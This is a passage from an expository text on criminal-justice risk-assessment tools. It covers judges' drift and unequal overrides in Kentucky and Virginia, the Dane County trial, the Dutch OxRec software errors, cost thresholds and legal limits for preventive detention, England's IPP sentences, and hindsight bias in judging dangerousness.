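A score can reduce crime or the jail population only if it changes an official's decision. An error table shows how often an instrument's flags are right, but not whether anyone acted on them. In the earlier example of 1,000 bail defendants, the COMPAS label flagged 101 people, 12 of whom would be violent. Suppose the judge would have jailed 60 of the 101 without the score, including eight of the 12. The label can then change at most 41 decisions and prevent violence by at most four people. If the judge disregards the label half the time, it prevents violence by about two people, even though the instrument is just as accurate.

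To measure the effect of using a score, researchers have to compare similar cases that officials decided with and without it. They have done this for bail in Kentucky and Wisconsin and for sentencing in Virginia, and found much smaller effects than one might expect from the accuracy figures.

### Drift in Kentucky and Virginia

A 2011 law in Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Release without money bail became the default for defendants rated low or moderate risk, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) uses records of more than a million criminal cases to compare decisions before and after the law.

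Judges in Kentucky began granting release without money bail much more often, but the share of defendants who got out of jail rose only slightly. Many of those who no longer had to pay would probably have found the money anyway. Missed hearings and pretrial crime also rose, although supporters of risk assessment had hoped that more defendants could be released without such increases. The changes then faded as judges returned to their old habits.

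This gradual return is called drift. The simulation of New York bail decisions described earlier could not capture it, because it assumed that someone would follow the algorithm. The 2011 law in Stevenson's comparison also changed drug sentencing and other bail rules, so some of the initial effect may have had nothing to do with the scores.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first circulated in 2019, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found drift in Virginia too. They studied the state's diversion instrument for property and drug offenders, and another for sexual offences that allows judges to give high scorers longer sentences. They looked at how sentences changed when the state introduced the scores, and compared defendants who scored just above and just below a cut-off.

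Judges gave people with low scores shorter sentences than they otherwise would have, and people with high scores longer ones. But the researchers found no robust evidence that using the scores reduced reoffending, and no detectable fall in overall incarceration. Judges often imprisoned people whom the instrument had recommended for diversion, and they appeared to rely on the scores less over time.

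Part of the explanation is that judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, on the view that a young person is less to blame, and they continued to do so after courts began using the scores. Young defendants score high because they are more likely to reoffend, so following the scores strictly would have meant longer sentences for them.

Some of this reflects judges' views about what people deserve rather than poor prediction. A judge may know that a 19-year-old man is likely to reoffend and still think he deserves a shorter sentence because he is young. But because age predicts reoffending so well, a court that refuses to punish people for being young gives up much of the benefit expected from the instrument's accuracy.

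### Unequal overrides

Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that Kentucky's new default benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. Before the law, judges offered release without money bail to both groups at similar rates. Afterwards, the rate rose to about 35% for white defendants and about 25% for Black defendants.

Albright found two reasons for the gap. Judges in counties with more white residents changed their behaviour more than judges elsewhere. Judges were also more likely to override the lenient default for a Black defendant rated moderate risk than for a similar white defendant with the same rating.

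An audit of the scores alone would miss racial differences in how often judges override the default. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white defendants are all rated moderate risk, and the rating is equally accurate for both groups. If judges override the default for 60 of the Black defendants and 50 of the white ones, ten more Black defendants have to pay or stay in jail. This disparity can persist even if judges keep using the scores for years, because they may use them differently for different people.

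Stevenson studied the same law and found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for different trends in different regions. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Albright measured the type of bail, whereas Stevenson measured whether people stayed in jail. Adjusting for region also removes most of the gap that comes from some counties responding more than others. That gap still matters to Black defendants in counties where judges ignored the new default.

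### A randomised trial in Dane County

Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and colleagues ran a cleaner test in Dane County, Wisconsin. They chose at random which cases came with a PSA score report, and judges decided the rest without one. The judge could release a defendant on a signed promise to return or require cash bail.

*Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (2023) analysed 1,891 cases and found that giving judges the PSA had little overall effect on their decisions, or on whether defendants missed court or were arrested again. Judges who saw the PSA appeared more lenient with women and stricter with men whom it rated risky, but these differences were small and uncertain.

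Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues then used the trial to ask whether the PSA made judges' decisions more accurate. The selective labels problem seems to make this impossible, but random assignment provides a way around it. Imagine two groups of 100 defendants, alike on average:

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a promise | 75 | 76 |
| Released and offended | 15 | 14 |
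| Released and did not offend | 60 | 62 |
| Required to post cash | 25 | 24 |

Both groups contain the same number of harmless people, though the researchers can't tell how many. If the judge with the score released two more harmless people, he must have demanded cash from two fewer. He also released one fewer person who offended, so he made three fewer mistakes in total. The calculation assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

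*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025) reports that, in the real trial, the PSA's recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of judges' decisions about cash bail. Following the recommendations automatically would have made those decisions worse.

This trial is the strongest evidence available on the effect of showing a judge a score, but it comes from one county. It might also underestimate the effect if judges who often saw the PSA learned how it scores defendants and applied the same reasoning in cases without it. A trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, but its results are much harder to reconcile with a large one.

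### OxRec in the Netherlands

Dutch probation officers have used the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OxRec) since 2018 when advising prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted people. On 12 February 2026 the justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, which found that the probation service had never applied the tool correctly.

An officer enters 13 facts about a person, and each answer raises or lowers a score. For violent reoffending, for example, drug misuse adds 0.4117 and being a woman subtracts 1.364. One formula then converts the score into a probability for prisoners, and another does so for everyone else. The report to the court gives the percentage and a label. For the risk of any new offence within two years, the label is "low" below 30%, "medium" from 30% and "high" from 50%.

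The Inspectorate found three faults in the probation service's software:

- It used the prisoners' formula for people outside prison and the other formula for prisoners. This made people outside prison look more dangerous than they should have, and prisoners less.
- It classed prisoners who had served less than six months as non-prisoners. Because the formulas were swapped, these people ended up with the right one by accident.
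- It gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 when predicting general reoffending. In a model of this type, that lowers a risk of 40% by less than two percentage points, so the swapped formulas were a far bigger problem.

The service had also dropped two factors that the original tool used. It did not count severe mental illness, such as psychosis, so people who had one got scores that were too low. To avoid discrimination, it ignored each person's migration background and gave everyone 30.75% of the points for a migrant, which was the percentage of migrants among the Swedish prisoners in the original data.

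To estimate the damage, the Inspectorate ran the correct and faulty versions on every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in all.

| | Any new offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations with risk set too low | 75% | 58% |
| Average error when too low | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average error when too high | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Correct category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
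| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), says that the probation service misjudged the risk in about a quarter of its recommendations. The report's figure is just over 21%, and this is a share of answer combinations, not of people. The simulation gives rare and common combinations equal weight. For example, women make up half the combinations but far less than half of the people who come before criminal courts. The service used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, and nobody has shown what share of those assessments had the wrong label.

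The direction of the errors is uncertain for the same reason. The Inspectorate says that correct scores would mostly have been higher, and news reports focused on the danger to the public. But the swap raised the scores of people outside prison. If those people made up most of the real caseload, scores may have been too high as often as too low. The benchmark for a "correct" score also appears to include migration background, so some of the 21% may be due to the service leaving it out, which it had good legal reason to do.

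### Old data from another country

Even without the software faults, OxRec was poorly suited to how Dutch officers used it. Its weights come from data on 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. Dutch officers applied it to prisoners, people serving sentences outside prison, and suspects who had not been convicted.

The developers tested the tool on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012 before the service adopted it. The AUC fell from 0.75 in Sweden to 0.68, and the tool greatly overestimated reoffending. The developers corrected the average by lowering everyone's predicted risk by the same factor, but kept the Swedish weights, so the percentages could still be wrong for particular people.

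Definitions had changed as well. In Sweden a person counted as employed if he had at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch version also counted volunteering and looking after children. Eleven of the 13 items differed in some way. The developers acknowledged that this might have reduced accuracy. The service could have recalculated the weights using its own records after 2018, but it never did. It also had no regular check that would have revealed the poor fit or the swapped formulas.

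### Neighbourhood and income

OxRec also includes a question about income and a score for the person's neighbourhood. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because some Dutch neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background. In a joint article, the probation service and Seena Fazel, who led the tool's development, replied that OxRec has no questions about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score changes the result by only 0 to 2% on average. The minister at the time argued that the neighbourhood score measures social and economic status.

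Neither reply answers the objection that an item can stand in for ethnicity without mentioning it. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers both the neighbourhood score and income likely proxies for race or nationality. It accepts such proxies only under strict conditions, including that they substantially improve the prediction. If the neighbourhood score has as little effect as the service claims, it is hard to see how it could meet that condition. Nobody has tested how much accuracy the tool would lose without the income item. The Inspectorate concluded that the present use of both items is unlawful, though it did not measure whether OxRec had disadvantaged people with a migration background.

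The government has been more cautious. In a written exchange in Parliament, the state secretary for justice, Van Bruggen, agreed that ignoring factors linked to reoffending could make assessments less realistic (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)*, 2026). She said the probation service would remove items only if they led to unjustified distinctions, and that it was still investigating whether they did.

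### Excessive deference

In Kentucky and Virginia the scores gradually lost influence. In the Dutch probation service, officials may instead have trusted the score too much. The service's written policy was that OxRec supports an officer's judgement and never replaces it. Yet a training podcast told officers that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested that officers who thought someone was a medium risk when the OxRec result was low could check whether the percentage was a point or two from the boundary and adjust their opinion accordingly.

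The coin-toss remark was unfair to the officers. Formulas usually predict somewhat better than people do, but most studies do not find that people are guessing. The remark also made the tool look better than it was, since its ability to rank Dutch offenders was only modest.

The software's design also encouraged officers to defer to the score. It displayed the OxRec result and immediately prompted the officer for a final rating, without showing which answers had produced the score. Officers could depart from the result but had to justify doing so. Some of the five officers the Inspectorate interviewed said they gave OxRec as much weight as their own view, that it saved them some thinking, and that it could settle doubtful cases. Others said they still had to give full reasons and could certainly disagree.

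Officers' final ratings matched OxRec in 78% of cases. This could reflect deference to the score, but an officer and a formula that both give heavy weight to criminal history would often agree anyway. The best way to test for deference would be to withhold the score in randomly chosen cases, as in Dane County. Comparing officers' ratings before and after the Dutch service stopped using OxRec would also help.

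Drift, unequal overrides and deference need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse. Requiring written reasons for every override may slow drift and expose unequal treatment, but it also makes agreeing with the score the easiest option, which is dangerous if the score is wrong. Albright's later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), suggests that officials may defer to a score even without believing it. She found that an explicit recommendation of leniency made Kentucky judges substantially more likely to be lenient in borderline cases, apart from any effect of the information in the score. She attributes this to the recommendation giving judges some protection from blame if a person they release commits a violent crime.

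### The pause and its aftermath

After the Inspectorate warned them in July 2025, the probation organisations corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. The justice ministry told Parliament in a letter, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), that a responsible pause had needed careful preparation. Officers now rely on structured judgement, and a colleague checks their work. The ministry thinks OxRec makes advice more consistent and efficient, so it wants to bring the tool back once the service has fixed it.

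There has been no public announcement that use has resumed. In August 2026, the government's Algorithm Register entry, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, still listed the tool as "in development" and stated that researchers were repeating the Dutch validation. The ministry promised Parliament a progress report in the autumn.

Nobody is likely to learn how much harm the errors did. Jessica Westerik, director of the largest of the three probation organisations, said she could not rule out that some people had left prison too early or received longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). Van Bruggen said there were no known cases of people who had demonstrably received heavier punishments because of the algorithms. But the ministry had already told Parliament that it could not reconstruct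 how officers would have advised with correct scores, so the lack of known cases is little reassurance.

Returning to human judgement does not guarantee careful assessments either. The UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that only 28% of probation cases in 2024 had an adequate assessment of the risk of harm. This figure measures the quality of the assessments, not the accuracy of officers' predictions. A hurried officer can miss a threat to a former partner with or without a score, and when a tool like OASys relies on that officer's answers, the omission can make the score wrong as well.

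## How certain must a prediction be to justify confinement?

Officials will confine some harmless people whether they rely on a score, their own judgement or both. One way to decide how many such mistakes to accept is to compare the burden of confinement with the harm it prevents. Critics object that this lets the state jail people for things they have not done. Courts have approved preventive confinement anyway, usually without saying how likely the harm must be.

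### The cost threshold

Suppose that confining a man costs C, counting the harm to him as well as the expense, and that he would otherwise cause a harm H with probability p. If confinement is sure to prevent the harm, its expected benefit is p × H, so it pays only if

p > C ÷ H

In an example from *Dangerous Defendants* (2018), the law professor Sandra Mayson compares the cost of detaining a defendant, $40,300, with the cost of an aggravated assault, about $119,800 including the victim's suffering. By this comparison, detention is justified only if the defendant's chance of committing such an assault is at least 33.6% (40,300 ÷ 119,800).

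Actual flags fall well short of that. In an early evaluation of the PSA that Mayson cites, 8.6% of the defendants flagged for violence had a new arrest for violence within six months. If every such arrest had been for aggravated assault and detention had prevented all of the assaults, each detention would have cost $40,300 and saved about $10,300 on average.

As noted earlier, detention may prevent only part of the harm. It may also make a person more likely to offend later, if he loses his job or home while in jail. If e is the share of the harm that detention prevents and L is the expected cost of the extra later offending, the test becomes

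p > (C + L) ÷ (e × H)

| Effect of detention in Mayson's example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Prevents the assault | 33.6% |
| Prevents the assault, but adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a later one | 39% |
| Prevents half the expected harm | 67% |
| Prevents half the expected harm and adds the 5 points | 77% |
| Prevents a third of the expected harm | Over 100% |

The last row, where even a perfect prediction would not justify detention, may be close to the truth for some defendants. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang's study of bail judges found that detention had no net effect on future crime among defendants whom some judges would release and others would detain. It prevented offences before trial but increased offending afterwards. In *Research roundup*, Nam-Sonenstein (2024) makes the stronger claim that jail worsens both public safety and court attendance from the first day, though he was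 writing for an advocacy group.

The threshold is much lower when the possible harm is greater. In the simplest version of the test, if a court values a life at $10 million, a 0.4% chance of a killing is enough to justify confinement. It could therefore make sense to detain a man over a small but specific risk that he will kill his former partner. A flag for general violence can't justify detention in the same way, because most of the offences it predicts are far less serious.

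The test also applies to each person confined, not to the flagged group as a whole. The invented instrument in the first section flagged 320 people, of whom 37.5% reoffended, which is above the 33.6% threshold. But 200 of them were in a band where only 30% reoffended. Detaining those 200 would do more harm than good, even if all the offences were aggravated assaults.

### How bad is a month in jail?

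The dollar value people place on liberty depends heavily on their wealth, since a rich person can pay more to avoid jail than a poor one. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), Stevenson and Mayson therefore asked people to compare time in jail directly with being the victim of a crime.

Stevenson describes the survey in *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, a University of Virginia School of Law podcast. Respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being the victim of a crime. They then chose between the two, for example between spending a month in jail and being burgled. Anyone who chose the month was offered a longer stay, and after a few choices everyone stated how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the crime. The researchers asked respondents to imagine both experiences happening to themselves because they expected people to care less about a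 stranger in jail.

*Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, the researchers' summary of their survey in The Appeal, reports that the median respondent thought a day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault. Nearly a third of respondents said that they or someone they loved had been incarcerated, and their median answers were almost identical.

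By these values, a month in jail is as bad as a serious assault, so a court would have to be certain of the assault to justify detaining someone that long. A 50% chance of a serious assault within two weeks would justify detention for those two weeks. Stevenson and Mayson compare this with a validation study of COMPAS in which even the highest-risk group had a 2.5% chance of a new arrest for violence within a month. At that rate, a court would have to jail 40 such people for a month to prevent violence that would lead to one arrest.

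There are several reasons to doubt the exact ratio. Arrests miss many offences, but even if there were four violent offences for every arrest, the court would still have to jail ten people. The survey didn't ask about rape or murder, which would justify more detention. A median also ignores how strongly people feel, whereas a cost-benefit test would normally add up everyone's losses. Inquest's *Choosing Freedom* acknowledges that people may misjudge what jail or crime is like, and that the method leaves out harm to families and communities. A similar survey by Jane Bambauer and Andrea Roth found that women were more willing than men to suffer an attack to avoid prison, while Stevenson and Mayson found no such difference. Their survey is still good evidence that a month in jail is a serious harm, and a tenfold gap leaves a lot of room for error.

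Stevenson and Mayson suspect that courts detain so many people because they give less weight to a defendant's suffering than to a victim's. They argue that courts may not do this, because punishment before trial is banned. But they concede that it can seem unjust to give a defendant's welfare the same weight as that of someone he is credibly accused of threatening.

### Confinement without a crime

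Many people think the state may not confine a responsible adult for a crime he might commit, however likely it is. They argue that he can choose whether to commit the crime, and that the state respects this ability only if it waits for him to choose. Alschuler's *Preventative Pretrial Detention and the Failure of Interest-Balancing Approaches to Due Process* (1986) defends a less absolute version, which allows preventive detention only with significant proof of past wrongdoing or of an inability to control one's behaviour.

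Defenders of preventive detention often point to quarantine. Health officials can confine a traveller who has been exposed to a dangerous infection, even though she has done nothing wrong and may not be infected. If that is acceptable, the state doesn't always need a past offence to confine someone.

The quarantine analogy has limits. The traveller can infect people without deciding to, whereas a defendant has to decide to attack someone. Quarantine usually ends within weeks, sometimes sooner after a negative test, but no test can prove a defendant harmless. The analogy also implies that if the state confines a man only to protect others, it has no reason to make his conditions harsher than safety requires, which is awkward for the jails we have.

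Slobogin, in *A Jurisprudence of Dangerousness* (2003), considers four objections to preventive detention: that predictions are unreliable, that detention is punishment in disguise, that it violates the principle of legality, and that it dehumanizes people. He concludes that none of them justifies a complete ban. To account for people's ability to choose not to offend, he would limit such detention to those who are "undeterrable", meaning they characteristically don't know their conduct is criminal or would commit crimes despite certain and significant punishment. Most defendants would probably not meet that test.

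The objection is weaker after a conviction. If a robbery deserves three to six years, a parole board that uses risk to choose a release date within that range never holds anyone longer than he deserves. Slobogin (2021) proposes a system like this. A robber who would not reoffend might still serve three extra years because of a mistaken score, but he would not be confined solely for a predicted crime.

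### Groups and false positives

The earlier objection that a group's rate is not evidence about one defendant also applies to a judge who uses no instrument. A judge who thinks a young man with two assault convictions looks dangerous is relying on a rougher group rate, drawn from the cases the judge remembers. The objection to the instrument is stronger when the judge has specific evidence, such as a recent threat, that the instrument doesn't measure.

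A harmless person may also claim a right not to be a false positive, a phrase from the title of Steadman's 1980 article. The argument is that the state may not knowingly jail harmless people to protect others, and that a court detaining everyone with a violence flag knows most of them are harmless. The usual reply is that future victims are innocent too, and the court knows that some of the people it releases will hurt someone. Ronald Allen and Larry Laudan argue that the state bears direct responsibility for the harm done by a dangerous defendant it releases.

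Detaining a harmless person is somewhat worse than releasing a dangerous one, because the state does the jailing, while another person commits the crime. Criminal trials reflect this difference by requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt, even though some guilty people go free as a result. But trials still convict some innocent people, so a right never to suffer from the state's mistakes would rule out punishment as well as preventive detention. The difference is better understood as a reason to set a high threshold for detention than to ban it.

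### The visitors to the motor office

Mayson imagines a state that runs risk scores on everyone renewing a driving licence and jails those with at least a 16% chance of arrest in the next six months. Most people would be appalled. Yet 16% was the arrest rate for defendants whom a Florida instrument classed as high risk. If that risk is too low to justify jailing the drivers, something else must justify jailing the defendants.

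Mayson argues that the state shouldn't take away a defendant's liberty because of his guilt until it has proved that guilt, and fewer than 70% of felony arrests in the United States lead to a conviction. The charge can still count as evidence of risk, but the risk score should already reflect it. Detaining a defendant also takes slightly fewer resources because the police have already arrested him. In Mayson's example, this lowers the threshold for detention from 34.4% for a visitor to 33.6% for a defendant, a difference too small for any instrument to detect.

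Mayson concludes that the state has no more right to detain a defendant for general dangerousness than to detain anyone else with the same risk. She calls this the parity principle. It does not cover detention to stop a defendant from fleeing or threatening witnesses, since those risks arise from the case. The principle still permits preventive detention, and Mayson would allow it for a substantial risk of serious violence within six months, though she leaves open what counts as "substantial".

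The principle is persuasive as a test of consistency, but a legislature could satisfy it by detaining more people who have not been charged. Mayson relies on readers finding the motor-office scheme unacceptable, but a frightened public might accept it.

### Harcourt and Slobogin

Bernard Harcourt opposes using prediction to decide whom to police or how long to punish. In *Against Prediction* (2007), he argues that targeting high-risk groups can increase crime. If police watch young men more closely and everyone else less, the young men may offend nearly as often as before, while other people offend more.

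Harcourt also describes a "ratchet". Suppose 100 of 1,000 people in one group offend, and 50 of 1,000 in another. Police check half of the first group and a tenth of the second, and catch 50 offenders and 5. The first group committed two-thirds of the offences but makes up 91% of those caught, so the next predictions will make it look even more dangerous. He would rather have police search at random and courts punish people for what they did.

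Slobogin wants more use of risk assessment, under strict conditions. He would require a higher level of risk to justify longer or harsher interventions, a rule he calls the risk-proportionality principle. He would also require the state to choose the least drastic measure that reduces the risk. He expects good instruments to reduce imprisonment by showing how many prisoners are low risk.

Harcourt's argument about deterrence is weaker against confinement than against policing, because prison stops a man from committing burglaries outside it whether or not threats deter him. His worry about distorted records applies to both. Slobogin's hopes depend on legislators keeping his conditions, and the results so far are discouraging. Virginia's scores produced no detectable fall in imprisonment, and Louisiana used an instrument meant to target help to bar people from parole.

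### What American and Canadian courts allow

In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld a 1984 federal law that allowed judges to detain dangerous defendants before trial. Anthony Salerno, an alleged Mafia boss, had challenged the law. The court held that such preventive detention is regulation rather than punishment, and that the government's interest in safety can outweigh a person's interest in liberty. It stressed that the law covered serious charges and gave defendants a full hearing, but it did not say how likely the danger had to be.

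The federal law requires "clear and convincing" evidence of dangerousness. Pollanen cites a 1982 survey in which federal judges put that standard at about 75% certainty on average. He estimates that a violence flag is correct only 8% to 17% of the time at base rates of 2% to 5%. Comparing these percentages is an analogy, as Pollanen says. A standard of proof applies to whatever the court has to find, and a court could be 99% sure that a defendant belongs to a group with a 10% risk. The figures show that a flag is very weak evidence that someone will be violent, but they don't show that detaining that person is illegal.

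In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that Kansas could confine Leroy Hendricks indefinitely after his prison sentence ended. Hendricks had sexually abused children for decades and said that only his death would guarantee that he would never do it again. The justices allowed the confinement because he was dangerous and had a "mental abnormality" that made it hard for him to control himself. They classed it as civil commitment, so it did not count as a second punishment. By contrast, according to *Comment on Slobogin*, the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2010 that Germany's system of indefinite detention after a prison sentence was punitive and needed the same legal safeguards as punishment.

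Eric Loomis received six years in prison in Wisconsin after COMPAS rated him high risk, and he objected that the company that made it kept its formula secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider the score as long as it did not determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. The court also required written warnings, including one that the score identifies high-risk groups rather than individuals. A judge can comply by giving other reasons for the sentence, so it is hard to tell how much this limit protects defendants.

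Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner serving a life sentence, challenged five tools that Canada's prison service used, including the VRAG and Static-99. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had broken its legal duty to use accurate information by failing to investigate concerns, which it had known about for years, about the tools' validity for Indigenous prisoners. The court neither found the tools biased nor banned them. The ruling makes the agency that uses an instrument responsible for checking it, which is sensible because a prisoner could not run a validation study.

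### England's indefinite sentences

England and Wales tried preventive confinement on a large scale. From 2005, courts could impose imprisonment for public protection (IPP) on people convicted of certain violent and sexual offences who posed a significant risk of serious harm. If an offender had an earlier conviction for a listed offence, the judge had to presume that the offender was dangerous unless that would be unreasonable. The prisoner served a minimum term and then stayed in prison until the Parole Board was satisfied that confinement was no longer necessary to protect the public.

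Ministers expected about 900 such prisoners, but courts imposed the sentence on more than 8,700 people. Some had minimum terms of only a few months. Many could not get places on the courses they needed to show they had changed. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this had made the detention of three of them arbitrary.

Parliament removed the presumption in 2008 and abolished the sentence in 2012, but not for people already serving it. In March 2025 about 2,500 were still in prison. Around 1,000 of them had never been released, and the rest had been released and then recalled. More than 80 IPP prisoners have taken their own lives in custody. A 2024 law shortened the period of supervision after release, but successive governments have refused to resentence everyone, arguing that this would free dangerous people.

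Some of those prisoners probably are dangerous, and years of hopeless confinement may have made others dangerous. As with the *Baxstrom* patients, nobody can count the false positives while they remain locked up. The IPP rules also set a higher standard for release than for the original sentence. A judge needed to find a significant risk, but the Parole Board has to be satisfied that confinement is no longer necessary.

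### The EU's AI Act

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to predict whether a person will commit an offence based solely on profiling or personality traits. The examples in the Act's preamble include nationality, place of residence, debt and type of car. The ban doesn't cover systems that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime when verifiable facts already link that person to it.

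A reoffending score that an official weighs with other evidence will usually fall outside the ban because the assessment doesn't rest solely on profiling. The Act classes such systems as "high-risk" when police, prison or probation authorities use them. Their developers must manage risks, check data quality and allow for human oversight. An amending law has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

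It is unclear whether simple statistical tools count as AI under the Act. The Act covers systems that "infer" how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes those that only follow rules written by people. A points scale that an officer adds up by hand almost certainly falls outside this definition. Software like OxRec or RisCanvi is harder to classify, since it applies a fixed formula whose weights came from data. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which don't bind courts, suggest that some uses of linear and logistic regression fall outside the definition, but the passage is confusing.

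A prison service could therefore face heavier duties for using a random forest than for using a regression that makes the same mistakes about the same prisoners. Data protection law, including its limits on fully automated decisions, would still apply to the regression.

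## Why does danger seem identifiable in advance?

A legislature that confines people as dangerous assumes that officials can recognise them. The accuracy figures give little support for this when the feared crime is rare, yet the warning signs often look obvious after a killing. This is partly because reporters and investigators start with someone who has killed and go back through his records, where they commonly find threats, past violence or missed treatment. They rarely open the records of people with the same history who harmed nobody.

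### Reading the file backwards

In an invented group of 100,000 psychiatric patients, ten kill someone within a year. Eight of the ten had threatened someone beforehand, but so had 10% of the other patients, which is 9,999 people. Two different probabilities describe these threats:

- The chance that a patient who killed had made a threat is 8 out of 10, or 80%.
- The chance that a patient who made a threat will kill is 8 out of 10,007, or about 0.08%.

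An investigator who reads the ten killers' files learns only how many of them had made threats, but a nurse whose patient has just made a threat needs to know how likely people who make threats are to kill. The threat raises the chance of a killing from one in 10,000 to about one in 1,250, which is still far too low to identify the patient as a future killer.

Investigators can also decide what counts as a warning sign after reading a killer's file. Suppose they would count any of 20 things, and each appears in 10% of harmless patients' files, independently of the others. About 88% of harmless patients would then have at least one warning sign, and about a third would have three or more. Someone who reads only the killer's file may find four warning signs damning without knowing how often harmless patients have as many.

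### Judging a decision after the outcome

Knowing how a case ended also makes that ending seem more likely in retrospect, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people short accounts of historical events and clinical cases, and told some of them the outcome. Those who were told rated that outcome as more likely than those who weren't, even when he asked them to judge as if they didn't know it.

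LaBine and LaBine tested for hindsight bias in judgments about violence in 1996. They asked 297 adults to read about a therapist treating a potentially dangerous patient. The therapist did the same things in every version, but some readers learned that the patient later became violent, some learned that he did not, and some were not told the outcome. Readers who knew about the violence considered it more foreseeable, considered the therapist's actions less reasonable, and were more likely to find the therapist negligent.

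These readers were laypeople given a short summary, so the effect may differ in size for a professional panel that hears evidence for weeks. But in most experiments, warning people about the bias or telling them to ignore the outcome has helped very little.

### Predictable and preventable killings

In 1994 the British government began requiring an independent inquiry after every homicide by someone in recent contact with mental health services. Munro and Rumgay (2000) analysed 40 inquiry reports published between 1988 and 1997. They counted a killing as predictable if the inquiry panel thought the risk of violence at the time had been high enough for staff to act on. They recorded separately whether the panel thought anyone could have prevented it.

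| | Judged preventable | Not judged preventable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Not predictable | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Total | 26 | 14 | 40 |

In the 17 cases in the second row, the panels thought that nobody could have foreseen the violence, but that staff could have foreseen a relapse and treated it. One panel was certain that nobody could have predicted that the patient would cause a death, but also that staff could have prevented it by noticing that he was getting worse.

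A violent past did little to indicate when a patient would kill. Of the 40 patients, 24 had a violent past along with other long-term risk factors, but only eight of those 24 also showed signs of danger shortly before the killing. Another 13 had neither a worrying history nor recent signs.

Every panel knew that the patient had killed someone, and hindsight bias would tend to make the killing look predictable. Even so, the panels called only 11 of the 40 cases predictable, and the true number may be lower. The judgement that 26 cases were preventable is more doubtful, because a panel has to imagine how the patient would have behaved with better care, and it has no comparison group of patients who relapsed under equally poor care and hurt nobody.

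Munro and Rumgay concluded that better care for all relapsing patients would prevent more killings than trying to identify the dangerous ones. Their recommendation is sensible even if the panels overestimated how many deaths good care would prevent, because treating a relapse helps patients who would never have been violent, whereas detaining them as dangerous may not.

### Screening for future killers

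*The Predictive Value of Risk Categorization in Schizophrenia* (2011), by Large, Ryan and colleagues, applied a hypothetical tool with unrealistically high accuracy to the known rates of several harms. Its widely quoted estimate is that hospitals would have to detain about 35,000 high-risk patients to prevent one homicide of a stranger, because such killings are very rare.

The base-rate formula shows how the number can get so large. Suppose one patient in 140,000 kills a stranger in a given year. A tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% has a likelihood ratio of 4, so about one flagged patient in 35,000 would kill a stranger that year. The number would be much smaller for assaults, or for killings of relatives and acquaintances, because both are far more common. Of the people killed by mentally disordered offenders in Britain, only 13% were strangers.

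The British government has tried something similar with offenders. In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch revealed that the Ministry of Justice had been working on a "Homicide Prediction Project", later renamed "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment". Statewatch said the project used data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, and that documents it had obtained suggested these included victims and people with no convictions. The ministry said it had used data only on people with at least one conviction, and that the work was for research.

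The study by Setchi and colleagues described in the first section, which covers 274,811 people in the prison and probation caseload, appears to come from this project. It concerns serious violence, a much wider category than homicide, and this difference greatly affects accuracy. If 100 people in a caseload of that size killed someone in a year, even a flag with a likelihood ratio of 10 would be correct for only about one in every 275 people flagged.

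### Risk that fades

Danger also seems easier to identify when people treat it as a permanent quality of a person. Steadman objects that a person's risk can change over time, and that the stated level of risk is an assessor's judgement about how the person's history and future circumstances will combine. He credits Lidz and Mulvey's group with the idea of a conditional assessment, in which a clinician gives one probability if the patient stays sober and another if he doesn't.

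Age alone lowers risk, as it probably did for many of the *Baxstrom* patients, and so does time without a new offence. In a 2014 study, R. Karl Hanson, one of the developers of Static-99, and his colleagues combined 21 samples totalling 7,740 men convicted of sexual offences. Among high scorers, 22% had a new sexual offence on record within five years of release. Among high scorers who had already spent ten years in the community without one, 4.2% had one on record within the next five years. The rate for low scorers was between 1% and 5% throughout.

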